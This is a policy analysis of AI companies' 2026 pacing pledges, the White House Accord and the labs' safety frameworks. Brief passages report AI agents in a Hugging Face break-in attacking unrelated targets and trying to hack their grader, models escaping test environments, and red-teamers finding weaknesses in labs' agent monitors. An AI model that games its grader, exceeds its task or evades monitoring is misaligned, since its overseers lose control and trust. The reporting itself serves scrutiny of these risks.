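Amodei had previously asked only for the option to slow down. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must now improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons.

One was the speed of AI progress, which he wrote had increased drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement in his looser sense of the term. He thought this self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all".

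His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The economic damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not see the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, because less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

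Amodei, who called for a slowdown in 2026, said he had not supported one in 2023 because the extra time would have been useless then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent them on alignment.

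That argument is reasonable but incomplete. Companies and governments could have used extra time in 2023 to prepare the standards and verification methods that Amodei now says they need, regardless of how much researchers could have learned from the models of the time.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits a team of them on a continuing basis. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess how models are trained as well as the finished models.
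2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

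For the last step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, getting rival governments to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

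Only the first step, embedding evaluators, binds Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to make its competitors do the same. Embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not slow development themselves, and Anthropic has made no such promise. The essay sets no limit on the company's rate of progress and no date for starting to slow down. Amodei also warned that democracies should not slow by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead.

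### What his rivals endorsed

Berkowitz reports that three of Amodei's competitors replied the same day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working through.

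Of the three, Altman promised the most. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too, ABC News reported. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this held back its models' capabilities. He did not promise that OpenAI would slow its own development.

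Altman seems to mean something milder by pacing than Amodei, who wanted both safety work and a limit on progress. In a post quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Altman wrote that AI progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. On this view, safety work itself slows a company down, and nobody needs to set a limit on progress.

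Musk promised nothing in his three words. He had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but according to Berkowitz he had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls to slow down, so his support came as a surprise. He had suggested to The Economist that summer that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models, arguing that rivals understand the technology better than officials do and have a reason to keep each other honest. Hassabis endorsed the general direction but reserved judgment on the details. He doesn't have the final say at Google, so his post did not commit the company.

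### Who disagreed

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company should make sure its own models are safe, and that it already has the power and good reason to train them no faster than is safe, Huamani reported. He saw that reason as partly legal, because a company whose model causes harm could face "significant liability".

Zuckerberg is right that a company doesn't need permission to be careful, but his argument from liability is weaker. The threat of a lawsuit works best when the company can afford to pay for the harm and victims can trace it to the company. A court could not collect full damages for the worst outcomes Amodei describes, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a case.

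Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought market forces were enough. He said companies should pace themselves until they are confident they're releasing something the market would appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". Customers punish bad products, but they have much less influence over what a company does with a model it never sells. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which might leave its chips unsold.

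Microsoft's leaders took a middle position. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to letting a handful of companies control the effort and wanted other countries and academics to have a say. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely but complained that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse.

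David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. The dare is a little unfair, because Amodei's whole argument is that a company acting alone achieves much less. Still, none of the chief executives had said in that Saturday's announcements how much slower their own company would go.

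### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The text is only one page, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", plus a page of signatures.

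Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
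2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers are sensible, and they usefully cover training as well as release. The part about hacking addresses real events. Mascellino points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

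The accord does not mention slowing down. Its signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier when he opposed Amodei. Amodei signed it anyway and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

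Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, criticizes the pact's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has violated a sentence worded that way. The firmer "will" appears only near the end, where the signatories say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mascellino, who reads the text more generously, says they committed to the measures whether or not that happens.

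Under either reading, no one can enforce the accord. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and Martin finds nothing that legally compels the signatories to change their behaviour. He considers it closer to the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, though less detailed. He also argues that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, so they will slow down only if safety failures come to cost them more than falling behind. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) instead calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation.

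On December 3, the six companies agreed to deadlines under the accord at a meeting with officials from the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the terms. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027.

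The target date for the board committees is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates make the accord easier to check. On New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have to explain itself to the White House. It will be much harder to learn whether the auditor found anything. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it could meet every deadline without slowing the training of its next model.

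### The promises side by side

| Date | Speaker | Undertaking | Condition | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | "Stop competing with and start assisting" another project | A careful, value-aligned project is close to building AGI first | OpenAI judges for itself |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others | None; a belief that extinction risk "should be a global priority" | None | Nothing to check |
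| January 2026 | Hassabis | Would support a pause | Every other company and country joins | Nobody at present |
| January 2026 | Amodei | None; would prefer a slower pace | An enforceable agreement, or no chip sales to China | Nobody at present |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Would pause | Other frontier developers do so too | Nobody at present |
| Summer 2026 | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis | None; each asks for a body to test or certify models | Governments or the industry create it | The proposed bodies |
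| July 28, 2026 | About 1,200 employees | None; they ask for tools to pace AI development | The US government supports the effort | Nothing to check yet |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei, for Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei | Proposes common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Other companies agree, with government support | Embedded evaluators, if every company admits them |
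| September 2026 | Altman, for OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators | None stated | The evaluators |
| September 12, 2026 | Musk | None; "Dario is right" | None | Nothing to check |
| September 12, 2026 | Hassabis | None; calls the direction "correct" | Details still to be worked out | Nothing to check |
| September 29, 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | "Should" have four layers of controls; "will meet regularly" on standards | None, but no penalty | Auditors the companies hire; board committees |
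| December 3, 2026 | The same six companies | Safety team, auditor and timeline by December 31; minimum standards by January 31 | None, but still voluntary | The White House task force; the public, in part |

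## What do the companies' own safety frameworks oblige them to do?

Most of the leaders' promises depend on somebody else acting first. The companies' safety frameworks look more useful, because a company that writes one has to name the abilities it considers dangerous and explain what it will do when it finds them.

The frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add specified safeguards, or stop if it can't. This lets a company keep working while its models are fairly harmless. It also lets people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree in advance on what to do if it does. But the approach only works if the tests produce clear results and the company acts on the bad ones.

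Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds.

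That is a promise to halt, with no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But no one can enforce it, and each company sets its own thresholds, so each decides when the promise applies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first such framework eight months before the Seoul summit. It modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the American government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much help to a terrorist. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of tests of its ability to survive and copy itself without human help.

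Anthropic promised to test a model during training whenever its "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume only if it either put those safeguards in place or found that the tests had been too cautious and wrote better ones. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, but the current version of the policy does not repeat that promise.

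Anthropic also wrote that it could not justify carrying on by pointing to the same danger in other companies' models, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". It made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

Over the next two years Anthropic gave itself more room for judgment. Its changelog lists the revisions:

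- In October 2024 it replaced its fixed tests with a broader assessment of whether a model was far enough from a threshold, and doubled the maximum time between assessments to six months.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the same month it first switched on ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who can get into the systems that hold a model's weights (its trained parameters). It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards, and not from a few employees stealing a model.

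A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a bigger change. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and was putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge publicly how dangerous AI had become and argue for regulation to the US government. The policy now allowed an excuse that Anthropic had rejected in 2023, although the company never announced that it had used it.

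### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the general commitment to pause. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do separately from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the demanding standards are mostly in the second list.

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises "moonshot" research into better security, thorough records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. This work is worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete all of it and still fall short of what it recommends. It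 wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic did commit to publishing more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company describes as public goals, not hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Missing a goal would embarrass Anthropic but would not require it to stop anything.

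Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes that the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight claims to argue that its models won't cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, and includes Claude's review of that argument. Reports like this make it much easier for outsiders to find the weak points in Anthropic's reasoning. But the requirement only obliges Anthropic to explain its decision, so it can publish a worrying report and carry on.

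Two later revisions changed who reviews and reads the reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising the full text to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made this change because it was growing quickly and some information was very sensitive.

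### Appendix A

The commitments to delay that remain are in Appendix A of the policy, and they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes three scenarios:

1. **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
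2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it can.
3. **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

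"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first two scenarios therefore don't apply to a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not do much to speed up AI research.

Anthropic has not changed the three scenarios since February, but it has revised the research threshold, which changes when the first two can apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. On December 2, Anthropic still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, as the current version.

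### One case under the old and new policies

Suppose that Anthropic trains a model that crosses the research threshold, its safeguards aren't ready, and a rival is two months behind.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic must pause. The rival makes no difference unless it is reckless enough to count as an extreme emergency.

Version 2.2 is a little more flexible. If the missing safeguards are the ASL-3 ones, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can first approve an equally protective stopgap, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap is good enough, Anthropic must not train models of equal or greater ability until it meets the ASL-3 security standard. It could use the footnote to avoid this restriction, but only if a rival was about to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world.

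Under Appendix A, the first scenario probably doesn't apply, because a rival two months behind will "soon" have such a model. Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "significant lead", so it has some room to decide otherwise. In the second scenario, if the rival and every other competitor near the threshold can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. If any of them can't, or Anthropic can't tell, Anthropic has no commitment to delay.

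Anthropic therefore has the most freedom to continue when its rivals are most careless, which is when another dangerous model might do the most harm. The board and the trust would still have to approve a decision that relied heavily on the risks from rivals' models.

If the rival were a year behind, Appendix A would require Anthropic to delay until it could make a strong case for safety or until its lead was no longer significant. But Anthropic would first need clear evidence about what its competitors were building, and they keep their best models secret for months. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which scenario it is in. When the evidence is unclear, the commitments don't require it to delay.

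### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic's central argument is that developers face a collective action problem, in which all would gain by holding back together but each fears losing by holding back alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The world could end up less safe as a result. How often this is true depends on how close the rivals are and how they would respond. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation had not yet arisen.

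Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, the science of testing was too immature to show definitively whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards needed at higher levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

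The last of these is Anthropic's best argument. If nobody can build the safeguards that a level requires, a company that reaches that level must either stop indefinitely or define the level loosely enough to comply. Anthropic considered the second option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Admitting that it would not keep the old promise was more honest than keeping the wording but making it meaningless.

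The argument from unclear tests is weaker. Unclear tests explain why Anthropic's thresholds didn't persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. Anthropic accepted this when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models needed them.

Critics of the change say Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as binding, and the record supports them. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote to support a British government initiative, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In October 2023 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. *Anthropic's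 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes the earlier versions as committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

People may well have joined Anthropic, or trusted it more than its rivals, partly because of that promise. The critics have a weaker case if they mean that Anthropic broke its own rules. The board could always amend the policy after consulting the trust, and anyone who read the 2025 footnote knew that Anthropic could loosen the policy in response to competition. But the company had prominently advertised its promise to pause and put the exception in a footnote, so it bears much of the blame if people were misled.

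The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic has never publicly renounced. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company define intolerable risk, and that a risk is more tolerable if the world faces it anyway. But by that reasoning, a company with a reckless competitor would almost never have to stop.

### The other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's framework is stricter than Anthropic's on one point. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has built or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable protections. A rival two months away from building such a model would not qualify. OpenAI must first confirm that the condition has been met, and must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe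 harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the same hypothetical case, OpenAI could generally continue training a "High" model but not release it. If the model reached "Critical", OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. Since OpenAI writes that standard itself, it would control how long the halt lasted.

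Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Before a model that reaches one of these levels goes on general release, an internal body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research, addressing a gap in frameworks that restrict only release. But Google DeepMind treats some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and has written that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. This is much vaguer than OpenAI's clause about competitors, which has specific conditions, so it's hard to say what the framework would oblige Google to do in the two-month case.

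Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophes and the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that the promise no longer applies once a competitor offers a model with the same ability.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies on numerical limits. To deploy a model, xAI must keep its rate of dishonest answers below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and have it answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about topics such as biological weapons. Fixed numbers have the advantage that a rival's behaviour doesn't move them. These particular numbers are not very reassuring. A model that lies 40% of the time would pass the first test, and neither measures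 how dangerous the model would be if someone got around its refusals.

| Framework | Who decides whether to go ahead | Can a rival's conduct loosen it? | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if rivals' risks play a major role | Yes; the main commitments to delay depend on rivals | The board, after consulting the trust |
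| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the Foundation's safety committee can block a release | Yes, if a rival has already built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the same group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal councils | Yes, on loosely defined terms | Google |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior managers | Arguably, through the word "uniquely" | Meta |
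| xAI, August 2025 | xAI, with a member of staff responsible for each risk | Not through its numerical limits | xAI |

None of the five companies needs outside permission to change its framework. Even the Long-Term Benefit Trust has only a right to be consulted on changes to Anthropic's framework.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

In 2026 two companies declared that they had reached some of the most serious thresholds in their frameworks.

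OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Independent tests support the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute turned off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, so the tests measured the models' abilities and not how well OpenAI controls them.

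OpenAI released both models, the first after its summer pause in training. So OpenAI can sell a model with its highest rating, "Critical", as long as the company has adequate safeguards. This may be a reasonable rule, since defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. But OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, also decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's declaration on AI research

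Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been hard to define. As of February 2026, a model would cross it if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. These differ because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

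In April Anthropic chose the second meaning and illustrated it with numbers. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement in what Anthropic calls "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic also added a separate test for crossing the threshold, which is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

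In July Anthropic made the test of speed harder to meet. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic explained that if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. The distinction is sensible if the aim is to detect recursive self-improvement. Anthropic made the change about four months before declaring that it had met the test.

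On November 10, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall pace of its work and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. However, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold.

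Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required security able to withstand attacks by states, and Anthropic would have had to pause or restrict its work if it could not provide adequate protection. Under version 3.4, the declaration triggers the security research, record-keeping and testing that Anthropic planned for this stage. An outside review becomes compulsory when a Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk.

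It is less clear whether the declaration triggers Appendix A. If no current model is "highly capable", the first scenario can apply only if Anthropic will "imminently" develop one. Even then, this scenario would require clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would be hard to find when OpenAI has unreleased models strong enough to solve famous problems in mathematics. The second scenario would require strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold had contained the risk, which nobody outside those companies can provide.

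On November 30 Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking ability, so the policy seems to have allowed the delay but not required it.

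## How well have voluntary commitments worked, in AI and in other industries?

Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it, but one decision is little evidence of how reliably companies keep their word. AI companies have been making voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires, for more than three years, long enough to check some of them. Scientists, chemical companies and nuclear operators have much longer records.

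### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined a year later. xAI never did. The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and have outsiders do so too ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
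3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. put AI to work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and accepted only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

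OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, although Meta had less to protect because it was giving away the weights of its best models at the time. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

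The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated content. That figure overstates how much companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and so met the commitment without having anything to mark.

These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe their security in detail. Still, every security point went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

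Wang and colleagues were generous in other ways. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They also didn't try to measure what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, which they would have done anyway to market them.

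Part of the problem was that the commitments were vague and the White House set up no way to check compliance. For example, nobody can say exactly when a company has done enough to "empower" its safety team. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

### Later grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, grades the companies by a different method in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, partly through an optional questionnaire for the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling AI as capable as people.

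| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The three Chinese developers in the last of these editions, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored between D and D-. Most of the American companies improved a little over the year, but none scored above a D for its plans to control AI at or beyond human level, the area that matters most for loss of control. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so readers might expect it to grade harshly, but outside experts set the grades.

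Grades also depend on what the grader looks for. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that examines only how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% in July 2025. It put Meta (22%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). Graders agree that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than most and that no company does well, but small differences in rank don't mean much.

The companies became less open during 2025. Their average score in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40. Some of the drop occurred because the researchers made the questions harder and changed the list of companies.

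The biggest change since then is that some companies have let a few outsiders test their internal systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR had not verified this. Some American states now also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so some of the disclosure that the 2025 graders counted as voluntary is now required by law.

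### Four promises against the record

General scores can hide what happened to a particular promise. The best-known case is Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026. The four promises below were smaller and should have been easier for the companies to keep.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised this work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the group had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

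That summer, OpenAI told a group of senators who had asked about the pledge that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. This seems inconsistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the new team's problem. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it is on course. Outsiders can't check without an account of how the company has used its chips. The pledge also matters less now, because OpenAI has far more computing power than it had secured by mid-2023.

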